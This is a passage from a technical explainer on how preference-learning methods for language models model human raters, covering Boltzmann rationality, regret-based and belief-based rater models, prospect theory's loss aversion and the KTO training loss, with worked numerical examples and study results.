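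Suppose the formula gives route A a 20% chance each day. The chance of four days of A in a row is then 0.16%, and the chance of A on day five is still 20%. If instead one commuter in five has a fixed habit of taking A, the chance of the same four days is 20%, and A is nearly certain on day five.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative moves the formula from single choices to whole policies, where a policy is a rule for how to act in every situation. The probability that a person follows policy π is

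$$p(\pi) \propto e^{b J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy earns on average. This gives a starting guess about the person, with better policies more likely. Each action the person takes then updates the guess by Bayes' rule, so the prediction can settle on a consistent mistake.

The Boltzmann policy distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The task was to predict a player's next move, with the reward known in advance. Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than chance in all three kitchen layouts. The Boltzmann policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate a large set of human games, even though it had to adapt to each player within a single game of less than three minutes.

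Cundy and Filan describe another source of repeated error. People plan with familiar routines, such as taking a taxi, and may never consider a faster option, such as borrowing a friend's bicycle. Ignoring this could lead to the conclusion that they enjoy taxi rides. When Cundy and Filan added such routines to their model, it predicted much more accurately which article players of a Wikipedia navigation game were trying to reach.

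Both results concern sequences of moves, and Laidlaw and Dragan did not test whether their model leads to better learned rewards. But the standard preference loss also assumes independence, since it adds up one term per label. If one rater labels 1,000 pairs and always picks the longer response, the loss treats the labels as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence that length is good, though they are equally consistent with a single habit.

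### Can a fitted b make up for a bias?

A developer might try to compensate for people's biases by lowering b, so that each answer counts for less. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people moving around a grid of coloured tiles, where the unknown reward was the value of each colour. They compared three ways of inferring the reward: assuming b = 1, fitting b from calibration answers, and using the exact model of the simulated person's bias.

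When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, overestimating b did far more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the better option's reward is higher by 1 and a person picks the worse option. At b = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 27%, so the mistake is only weak evidence against the true reward. At b = 5, the probability is 0.7%, and a few such mistakes can rule out the true reward. Underestimating b makes the method's conclusions less certain, but if a person never errs, the true reward still fits their choices as well as any other.

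This asymmetry arises because Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall scale of the rewards. A typical reward model's scores have no fixed scale, so the model would compensate for a wrong b by rescaling them.

They then gave the simulated people biases. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, others judged a route mainly by its most intense moment, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes (pessimists underestimated it).

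| Simulated bias | Kind of feedback | Effect of fitting b instead of assuming 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Demonstrations | Better learned rewards |
| Focus on intense moments | Demonstrations | Better learned rewards |
| Optimism or pessimism | Demonstrations | No improvement |
| Myopia | Comparisons | Much better, but over a narrower range of myopia |
| Myopia | Emergency stops | Slight improvement, within the margin of error |

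In one test that combined myopia with the focus on intense moments, an agent trained on the reward inferred with b = 1 lost 37% of the improvement it could have made over random behaviour. Fitting b cut the loss to 11%, and using the exact model of the bias cut it to 5%. The margins of error on these figures were around 10 points. In many other settings, fitting b did much worse than using the exact model.

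Fitting failed for two reasons. With strong optimism, no reward matched the person's behaviour well at any value of b. With extreme myopia, the Boltzmann formula matched the behaviour closely, but it did so equally well with nearly every candidate reward, so the right one could not be identified from the data. The second failure is harder to notice because the developer would see a good fit.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a user study in which seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards. They made the demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls, and fitting b improved the rewards learned from those demonstrations. Fitting b made no real difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Comparing two long technical answers is much harder than comparing two routes on a grid, so this result gives little reason to think a default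 b is safe for language models.

The value of b also affects which type of feedback is worth requesting. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were careful, and comparisons were more informative when people were error-prone, because a comparison between two well-chosen options leaves less room for an uninformative answer.

### What is a clip worth?

So far, each option has had a single number $v$ as its value. This is simple enough for a finished poem, but many raters judge something that stops partway, such as the short clips Christiano and colleagues used. To apply the Boltzmann formula to clips, a developer must decide what makes one more valuable than another, and the sources give three answers.

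Preference models usually assume that the rater judges a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues instead propose regret, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a belief-based model, in which the rater judges each decision by what they expect the system to do afterwards.

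The last two use the advantage of an action $a$ in a situation $s$, written $A^\pi(s,a)$. This is the total reward expected from taking that action and then following policy π, minus the total expected from following π all along. If π is the best possible policy, we write $A^*$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed.

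Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid where each step costs 1 point. In one clip a vehicle takes two steps towards its goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a rater who judges by partial return picks each clip half the time. The regrets are 0 and 4, so a rater with b = 1 who judges by regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

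All three models disagree in the following example, which adds numbers to one from Dandekar and colleagues. A car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland, and it loses 1 point for each minute of driving. Two clips, one for each road, show the first two minutes of the drive, with no accidents. After the clip, the cliff road takes one more minute and the inland road takes four more. The car loses an extra 50 points if it falls off the cliff, and the rater thinks this car has a 10% chance of falling during the rest of the cliff drive.

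| Rater model | Value of a clip | Cliff clip minus inland clip | Choices for the cliff (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r_t$ | −2 − (−2) = 0 | 50% |
| Regret | $\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$ | 0 − (−3) = 3 | 95% |
| Belief-based | $\sum_t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$ | −8 − (−6) = −2 | 12% |

In the last row, −8 is the expected total for the cliff road (three minutes plus a tenth of 50), −6 is the total for the inland road, and $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ is how the rater expects the car to drive. The term for the starting situation is the same for both clips, so it cancels. A rater who put the chance of a fall at 6% would be indifferent.

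If a developer fits the partial-return model to the 12% vote, the learned reward will rate the first two minutes on the cliff road 2 points lower than the first two minutes inland, although the two have the same true reward. The learned reward then includes the rater's doubts about this particular car, and would still include them if the developer later used it to train a better car.

Trusting the car too much also leads to a worse result. The 95% vote would steer training towards the cliff, where a car that falls one time in ten scores −8 on average instead of −6. Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that raters should judge by what the system will be able to do after training, even if that is far from perfect.

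One experiment tested the idea in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent made a random move some fraction of the time and simulated raters had a belief about that fraction, which could be wrong. When half the agent's moves were random, raters who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, against −8.45 for raters who assumed perfect play. When no moves were random, raters who assumed perfect play produced 7.92, and those who assumed half-random play produced 3.47. Accurate beliefs usually produced the best score, but when 10% of moves were random, raters who assumed perfect play produced 3.11, and those who knew the true fraction produced 1.47.

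### Evidence from a delivery van and a self-driving car

Knox and colleagues compared regret with partial return in a study of people hired online. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of the 143 people recruited, the researchers dropped 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep, leaving 50 people and 1,812 answers.

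The regret model predicted the answers better than partial return did. Its average loss on held-out answers was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answers. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

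The regret model also needed fewer answers. With about 180 or more, both models produced near-optimal driving every time, but with about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had even collected a second batch of clips solely to help the partial-return model, which, without that batch, had done worse than random driving.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Even so, the gap in predictive accuracy is small, and both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. The participants had also just learned the exact reward for every event, which raters of text never do.

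Dandekar and colleagues asked whether beliefs about a system change people's choices. They recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one saved time and the other drove more cautiously. For example, one car overtook a slow vehicle and the other stayed behind it. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched no video. After attention checks and random removals to balance the groups, 46 people remained in each.

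People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

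The result supports the idea that what raters have seen of a system affects how they judge it. It doesn't test the belief-based formula, which the researchers never fitted to the answers. A crash video might also make people care more about safety without changing what they expect from the car. Some evidence counts against this explanation. When asked which skills the car should learn, people who had seen the crashes wrote comments that GPT-4 scored as more negative about the car's safety.

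### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If raters judge by regret and the loss assumes partial return, training still produces a model that outputs a score for each action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that this score approximates the advantage, though the developer thinks it is the reward.

If the approximation were perfect, the mistake would do little harm. In every situation, the best action would score 0 and any worse action would score less, so an agent could reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking a best action. Training could even be faster, because each score already takes the future into account. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why the partial-return model works well in practice despite describing people poorly.

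Votes between clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to every step's score. In the grid where each step loses 1 point, driving one step away from the goal and one step back has a total advantage of −2. If the fitted scores are 1.5 too high at every step, they still predict the same votes, but the detour now earns 1 point. An agent that maximises the sum will go back and forth forever instead of making the delivery. If the scores are too low, an agent may rush to end a task that it should continue.

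Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated training runs, comparing agents that added up the scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each moment. The constant has no effect on the second kind, because it raises every action's score equally. The two kinds performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers correctly predicted which would do better from whether going in a loop earned a positive or a negative total.

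The same ambiguity remains even when raters do judge by partial return. Adding 2 points to every step of the grid task changes no votes, but it turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, so the best plan is to avoid the goal. In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues prove that a developer with unlimited votes can always identify the best policies if raters judge by regret, but not always if they judge by partial return.

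Their proof for partial return includes an example with luck. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. A perfectly consistent rater who judges by partial return prefers the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing clip, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is only worth taking if the prize is above 10. If the rater makes Boltzmann errors with b = 1, the votes could in principle show whether the gamble is worth taking, since the winning clip beats the safe one 99.988% of the time for a prize of 9 and 99.998% for a prize of 11, but no realistic data set could distinguish those rates. A rater who judges decisions would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe one to both if it is 9. The delivery study couldn't answer whether people judge luck this way because nothing in its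 task was random.

### How much of this applies to text?

When raters compare two complete responses to the same prompt, and nothing follows, all three models make the same predictions. The shared prompt makes the term for the starting situation cancel, and the rater has no later outcomes to hold beliefs about. The difference in regret is then the difference in reward, so the standard loss is no worse for ignoring the distinction. This holds even though a language model writes the response one piece at a time, because the rater judges the whole response.

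The models predict different choices when a conversation continues past the current turn. Suppose a user's request is ambiguous. One response guesses what the user meant, which is worth 1 and ends the conversation. The other asks a clarifying question, which is worth 0 by itself but allows a reply worth 3 on the next turn. With b = 1, raters who count only the current turn choose the question 27% of the time. Raters who assume the follow-up will be worth 3 choose it 88% of the time, and raters who expect a follow-up worth only 0.5 choose it 38% of the time.

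Developers of chat models have often trained on such comparisons as if each turn stood alone. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes little sense if the learned score is a reward, because rewards should add up over a conversation, but is reasonable if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for future rewards. The code is the same either way, so a developer who optimises one turn at a time doesn't have to decide which interpretation is right.

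A developer who adds up scores over many turns has to decide what the raters were judging. Adding the same constant to every response's score leaves the predicted votes unchanged, but it shifts the total more in longer conversations. The total could therefore favour longer or shorter conversations for reasons no rater had in mind. The same risk would apply to agents that work through many steps, such as editing a program and running its tests, if raters compare unfinished attempts.

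Neither human study used text, so we don't know which of the three standards raters apply to an unfinished conversation. The answer may also depend on the instructions. Knox and colleagues expect that training and interface design can shift people from one standard to another. To find out, researchers could show some raters only the clarifying question and others the question with the reply that followed. If the votes differ, the first group was not already judging the question by the reply the model would really give.

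## What does prospect theory say, and would raters' loss aversion distort a learned reward?

Unlike the Bradley-Terry model and Boltzmann rationality, prospect theory places the distortion in how the rater values outcomes, before any choice. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) to explain why people's choices between gambles violate expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Tversky and Kahneman extended it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) to gambles with any number of outcomes and estimated its parameters.

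The theory makes four claims about how people value uncertain outcomes:

- They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by the total they end up with.
- Their sensitivity diminishes with distance from that point. A second $100 adds less than the first.
- A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is loss aversion.
- They give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little.

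The first three make up the value function. Let $d = z - z_0$ be the difference between an outcome $z$ and the reference point $z_0$, so that a positive $d$ is a gain and a negative $d$ is a loss. The value of the outcome is then

$$v(z) = d^{\alpha} \ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(z) = -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha} \ \text{ for a loss}.$$

The exponent α sets how fast sensitivity diminishes, and λ sets how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25.

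A coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 pays $25 on average. With the median parameters and a reference point of zero, the win has a value of $150^{0.88}$, or about 82, and the loss has a value of $-2.25 \times 100^{0.88}$, or about −129. The average of the two is about −24, so a person with these parameters turns the bet down.

The fourth claim replaces each probability $p$ with a weight. For a gamble with one prize, the weight is

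$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain then counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%. The students' choices show the same pattern. The median student treated a 5% chance of $100 as worth $14 in cash, and a 95% chance as worth only $78. In the coin flip, the weights are 0.42 for the win and 0.45 for the loss, which barely changes the total.

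With all these medians, the formula implies that the person would need a prize of about $274 to accept a possible loss of $100. When the students stated the required prize directly, their median answer was $202. Medians of separately fitted parameters need not reproduce the median answer. Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the shape of the curves than on the estimates, but later authors have often treated 2.25 as a constant.

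It is unclear what probability weighting would mean for a rater, who compares two finished responses and sees no stated odds. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turns the value function into a training loss but leaves out the probability weights because people don't see a language model's full distribution of outputs. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) puts them back, assuming that people distort the probabilities of outputs as they distort those of money prizes. The value function raises the more immediate problem for a learned reward because it applies even without odds.

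### Where is the reference point?

One pair of questions from 1992 shows how much the reference point matters. The students compared two coin flips, one of which lost $20 or won $50. The other lost $50 or won an amount the researchers varied until the two flips were equally attractive. The median amount was $112, so offsetting an extra $30 of possible loss took an extra $62 of possible gain.

The researchers then added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose money. One flip now paid $50 or $120, and the other paid $20 or whatever amount made the two flips equally attractive. The median answer this time was $149, so an extra $29 on the higher payout made up for $30 less on the lower one. The lower payouts differed by $30 in both versions, but the students wanted more than $30 in return only when they could lose money.

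In that experiment, zero was an obvious reference point. Prospect theory has no general rule for where the reference point lies. People set it in a "framing" phase before valuation, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote that no formal theory of framing was available.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people measure gains and losses from what they recently expected to get. If the expectation was itself uncertain, people compare the outcome with each possibility, weighted by its probability. If someone expected either nothing or $100, with equal chances, and receives $60, that is a gain of $60 compared with nothing and a loss of $40 compared with $100, and each comparison gets half the weight. With λ = 2.25 and no curvature, the gain-loss feeling is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 40 = −15, so the $60 is slightly disappointing. Kőszegi and Rabin add this feeling to the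 ordinary value of the money, so the person is still glad to have it.

A rater's reference point could be an answer that is no help at all, the quality the rater has come to expect from this model, the other response being compared, or the answer the rater would have written. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that people may use more than one reference point at once, and that even the status quo is not always neutral. Experiments with money do little to show which of these raters use, because researchers usually assume the reference point.

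### How well has loss aversion held up?

The theory as a whole has held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the originals on 94% of the questions and on 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions, though the effects tended to be smaller. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers and also found diminishing sensitivity for both gains and losses. Its average for gains corresponds to an α of about 0.67, which implies more curvature than the 1992 median. Prospect theory does not explain why the estimates varied with the method researchers used to elicit choices.

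Neither project measured λ. Estimating it requires gambles that mix possible gains with possible losses, because when both gambles have only losses, λ multiplies every outcome and cancels out of the comparison.

The broadest evidence on λ comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Their 2021 working paper reports a median of 1.69, which is lower than the mean because a few very large estimates pull the mean up. About 94% of the estimates were above 1.

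Other ways of combining the evidence give smaller numbers. Brown and colleagues describe a rival analysis by Walasek and colleagues, who fitted one model to the raw data from 17 articles and got an average λ of 1.31. This approach avoids mixing incompatible definitions of λ but rests on only 19 estimates. An analysis of consumers' brand choices, which are perhaps closer to a rater's task than coin flips are, gave 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies. Given all these estimates, a typical value between 1.3 and 2 seems more defensible than 2.25.

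Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that, on balance, losses have no more impact than gains. *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* (Simonson and Kivetz, 2018) replied that this conclusion was overstated but the wider message was worthwhile. Much of the disagreement is about when the effect appears. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) found loss aversion more likely when experimenters presented the safe option as the status quo or used large numbers for the payoffs.

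Loss aversion also depends on the size of the amounts. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 2020 defence of loss aversion and a retest by Zeif and Yechiam. Zeif and Yechiam reproduced the original findings with the original design. But they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies, with 2,001 people, that showed gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. A rater who picks the worse of two poems loses very little, and neither poem is the status quo, so these findings are a reason to expect a λ nearer to 1 in ordinary labelling.

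### The range of amounts on offer

Measured loss aversion also depends on which other amounts people see. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested the idea that people judge an amount by its rank among amounts they have encountered. If gains are spread evenly up to $40 and losses evenly up to $20, a $10 loss is larger than half the losses, while a $10 gain is larger than only a quarter of the gains, so the loss should seem bigger. In four experiments, they varied the two ranges and found that the estimated loss aversion could disappear or reverse.

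André and De Langhe (2021) argued that the results are not evidence that loss aversion can disappear or reverse, and that the pattern comes from how the estimates were made. A reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, maintained that the range does change which gambles people accept, but agreed that λ estimated this way is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. So a λ estimated from one set of gambles may not predict choices in another set, let alone judgements of text.

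For a rater, the range would be the mix of responses in the labelling queue. If ranks matter there as well, raters will penalise bad responses more heavily when a developer has filtered out the worst ones before labelling, because each remaining bad response will stand out more.

### A bold answer and a safe one

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much a λ of 2.25 could distort a learned reward. A user asks why a program crashes. The model can either name a specific cause, which is right half the time, or list some general checks. A right diagnosis is worth 2 to the user, a wrong one is worth −1 because it wastes an afternoon, and the general checks are worth 0. The example assumes that the reference point is fixed at 0, that the value function has no curvature, and that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry rule applied to the values they feel.

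On average, the specific diagnosis is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so it is the better policy. Suppose raters can tell whether a diagnosis is right. They prefer a right diagnosis to the general checks 88% of the time, just as raters without loss aversion would. They prefer a wrong one 10% of the time, instead of 27%, because loss aversion lowers its value to them from −1 to −2.25. With enough votes, a reward model learns 2 for the right diagnosis, 0 for the checks and −2.25 for the wrong diagnosis.

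The learned reward ranks the three correctly. But the policy can't determine in advance whether a diagnosis will be right, so its choice depends on the average reward for offering one, which is (2 − 2.25)/2 = −0.125. If the policy starts out offering a diagnosis half the time and the penalty strength β is 0.1, it offers one 22% of the time after training. With the true values, it would offer one more than 99% of the time.

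If the reward model can't distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones, it fits a single reward to the pooled votes. Loss aversion lowers a diagnosis's share of those votes from 57% to about 49%, so its learned reward still falls just below that of the checks.

The reversal in this example needs λ to be above 2, and much of the evidence puts it lower:

| λ | Where the figure comes from | Average learned reward for a diagnosis (true value 0.5) |
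|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss aversion | 0.5 |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues' reanalysis of raw data | 0.345 |
| 1.955 | Mean found by Brown and colleagues | 0.0225 |
| 2.25 | Median found by Tversky and Kahneman | −0.125 |

More generally, a bold answer that is equally likely to help or to harm is worth trying if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. The learned reward is higher for the bold answer only if the gain is more than λ times the loss, so the policy is too cautious when the gain is between 1 and λ times the loss. With λ = 1.31, that range is narrow. Outside it, the policy still makes the right choice, though the learned advantage of a good risk is too small.

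If the reference point is fixed, loss aversion keeps single responses in the right order, so a developer who only picks the best of several responses still gets the best one. Loss aversion causes problems when training averages over outcomes that the policy can't control.

More votes would not expose the problem, because the felt values of 2, 0 and −2.25 fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A developer could detect the distortion only with a separate measure of quality, such as the hours that users lost to wrong diagnoses. (Whether the extra weight on losses is a mistake at all, or something users would endorse, is a further question that the votes can't settle.)

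### When the reference point moves

If the reference point shifts from one comparison to the next, the learned reward can even rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose responses A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0. Some raters compare A with C after a run of terrible responses, so both exceed their expectations. The felt gap is 1, and A gets 73% of the votes. Other raters compare B with C after a run of excellent responses, so both fall short of expectations. Loss aversion then stretches the felt gap from 0.6 to 1.35, and B gets 79% of the votes, so the learned reward ranks B above A.

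If nobody compares A with B directly, which is common in sparse reward data, the fitted reward puts B above A.

This example depends on loss aversion. Without loss aversion or curvature, a shift in the reference point adds the same amount to the value of both responses in a comparison, so the difference between them stays the same. When raters score single responses, the shift can change which response scores higher even without loss aversion (λ = 1). A rater who expects a quality of 2 scores A as a loss, and a rater who expects 0 scores B as a gain, so B comes out ahead. If expectations do set the reference point, that is a reason to prefer comparisons to scores, at least when raters see batches of very different quality.

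Reading order could also matter if raters treat the first response as the starting point and judge the second by what it adds and takes away. Suppose A is more accurate than B by 1, and B is clearer than A by 1.5, so B is better overall by 0.5. A rater who reads A first sees B as a gain of 1.5 in clarity and a loss of 1 in accuracy. With λ = 2.25, switching to B feels like a change of −0.75, and A gets 68% of the votes. A rater who reads B first sees A as a gain of 1 in accuracy and a loss of 1.5 in clarity, and A gets only 9%, so each response does better when it is read first. If half the raters see each order, A gets 38% overall, almost exactly its share among raters with no loss aversion. The usual precaution of randomising the order therefore removes nearly all of the bias here.

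### Loss aversion in raters, human and artificial

The values of λ in these examples come from studies of people betting money. Of the studies in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, 83% used money as the reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise take the shape of the value function and the figure of 2.25 from the 1992 gambles.

Loss aversion may be weaker when people give ratings than when they bet. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, note that the evidence for loss aversion in people's reported feelings is mixed, and weaker than in their choices. In the human experiment on which they modelled their own, people rated gains and losses about equally. Scoring a response from 1 to 10 is more like rating a gain or loss than accepting or refusing a bet.

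To measure λ in raters, researchers would need responses whose quality they know independently, such as summaries with a known number of errors. They could show one group a run of nearly perfect summaries and another a run of poor ones, then ask both groups to compare the same two mediocre summaries. If raters are loss-averse relative to their expectations, the first group should favor the better summary by a wider margin. With a λ of 2.25, if 73% of the second group chose the better summary, about 90% of the first group would. Researchers could detect that difference with a few hundred votes.

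Language models now do much of the judging, and Marks and Vollberg tested nine of them for loss aversion. The models chose between a sure amount of money and a coin flip, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, which is weak and inconsistent loss aversion by human standards. In the crash example, those values would give the specific diagnosis an average reward from 0.56 down to 0.21, so a policy trained on such a model's judgments would still learn to offer that diagnosis.

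Most of the models were risk-averse despite a low λ. When the sure amount and the coin flip had the same average payoff, they took the sure amount well over half the time. A judge like this could still favour safe answers when it is unsure whether a bold one is right.

The models also rated how each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When they rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains about 50 and large losses about −26. The ratings also grew very little with the amount. For the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, ratings grew as the amount raised to a power between 0.16 and 0.20, so a gain ten times as large was rated only about one and a half times as high. When the same two models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the exponents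 rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, nearly a straight line, and most of the asymmetry disappeared.

The models were answering questions about money, not judging responses, and they include older ones such as GPT-4o mini. But if AI judges treat quality the way these models treated money, they would give good and excellent responses similar scores when scoring them one at a time. A reward model trained on those scores would then give the policy little extra reward for improving a response that is already good. A simple way to check would be to ask the judge to score several responses in one prompt, which should widen the gaps between scores.

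## How do KTO and related losses use prospect theory, and does it explain their results?

Prospect theory entered language-model training through Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024. KTO needs only one response and a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas DPO needs a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Companies can collect KTO's labels cheaply from everyday use, and the hope was that more labels would make up for a weaker signal.

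### Building the loss

A value function needs an outcome and a reference point, and KTO takes both from the language model. The outcome of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. The unit is the nat: an $r$ of 1 means that training has made the response $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable as it was under the reference model.

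The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the policy's responses, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A response counts as a gain if training raised its log-probability by more than this average, and as a loss otherwise.

Sampling new responses at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a rough estimate of the reference point, z0. They take a small batch, pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and average the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative average with zero. Log ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 4 would give z0 = 2 for the whole batch. They avoid the matched responses because people often picked those for being very good or very bad, so their ratios are extreme. The estimate is biased, but they argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards outputs the person had recently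 judged.

The last ingredient is the shape of the curve. The power function from prospect theory made training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function, which also flattens out on both sides of the reference point:

$$v = \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) \ \text{ if desirable}, \qquad v = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) \ \text{ if undesirable}.$$

The loss for each example is its weight, $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, minus $v$. If both weights are 1, β is 0.1, z0 is 5 and a response has an $r$ of 15, the loss is 0.27 for a desirable label and 0.73 for an undesirable one. Training lowers the loss by making desirable responses more probable and undesirable ones less probable.

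KTO can also use comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues label the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable, so $n$ pairs become $2n$ examples. They call this assumption naive, and it does lose information, because the better of two terrible answers gets the same label as an excellent one.

### What happens to a split vote

For every split short of unanimity, the Bradley-Terry loss has a best reward gap. KTO has no such gap. If a share $q$ of the labels for a response are desirable and both weights are 1, the average loss is

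$$q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)).$$

This is a straight line in σ, so its minimum is at one end of σ's range. Training keeps raising the response's probability if more than half the labels are desirable, and keeps lowering it if fewer are. It pushes in the same direction whether 51% or 99% of the labels are desirable, though 49 times as hard at 99%. Only the flattening of the sigmoid, the end of training, and the need for all probabilities to sum to one limit how far the probability moves.

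Unequal weights move the threshold from one half to $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. If we set $\lambda_U$ to 2.25, the median λ from the 1992 gambling study, and leave $\lambda_D$ at 1, a response needs more than 69% desirable labels before training makes it more likely. The weights therefore determine how training treats outputs that raters disagree on, regardless of how the raters themselves feel about gains and losses.

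### Which losses are "human-aware"?

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider class they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the class if, apart from a constant, it is the average over the feedback data of

$$a \cdot v\big(r - \mathbb{E}_Q[r]\big).$$

Here $r$ is the log ratio times a normalising factor, $v$ is any function that never decreases, and $a$ is a nonzero number for each example. The reference point is the average of $r$ under $Q$, a distribution over responses. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

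*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that DPO is one of the human-aware losses it defines. The general form of these losses becomes the DPO loss when the normalising factor is β, the value function $v$ is log σ, the sign $a$ is −1, and the reference distribution $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected response. The rejected response then serves as the reference point for the chosen one.

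The theorem also covers PPO-Clip, the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. PPO-Clip uses the ratio between a token's probability under the policy and under an earlier copy of the policy. For tokens that did better than expected, it rewards raising this ratio, up to a limit such as 1.2. For tokens that did worse, it rewards lowering the ratio, down to a limit such as 0.8. Each rule corresponds to a $v$ that rises and has one flat part. The proof then uses a mixture of the policy and the reference model, in whatever proportion makes the reference point exactly zero.

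The theorem is correct, but we can learn little about psychology from it because the class is so broad. A member need not weigh losses more than gains or have diminishing sensitivity, and $Q$ need not match anything a person expects. Even a straight line, $v(z) = z$, is in the class. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used a straight line in KTO, the model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

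They also compared two members of the class, DPO and a version of PPO that trains on fixed data, with two methods outside it. One of the outside methods adds a marker for good or bad to each training example, and the other, SLiC, combines a margin between responses with an ordinary language-modelling loss. The members did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was significant only in models with 13 billion parameters or more. The comparison can't show that resemblance to prospect theory explains this result, because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, both members use the ratio of the model's probabilities to a reference model's, and neither outside method does.

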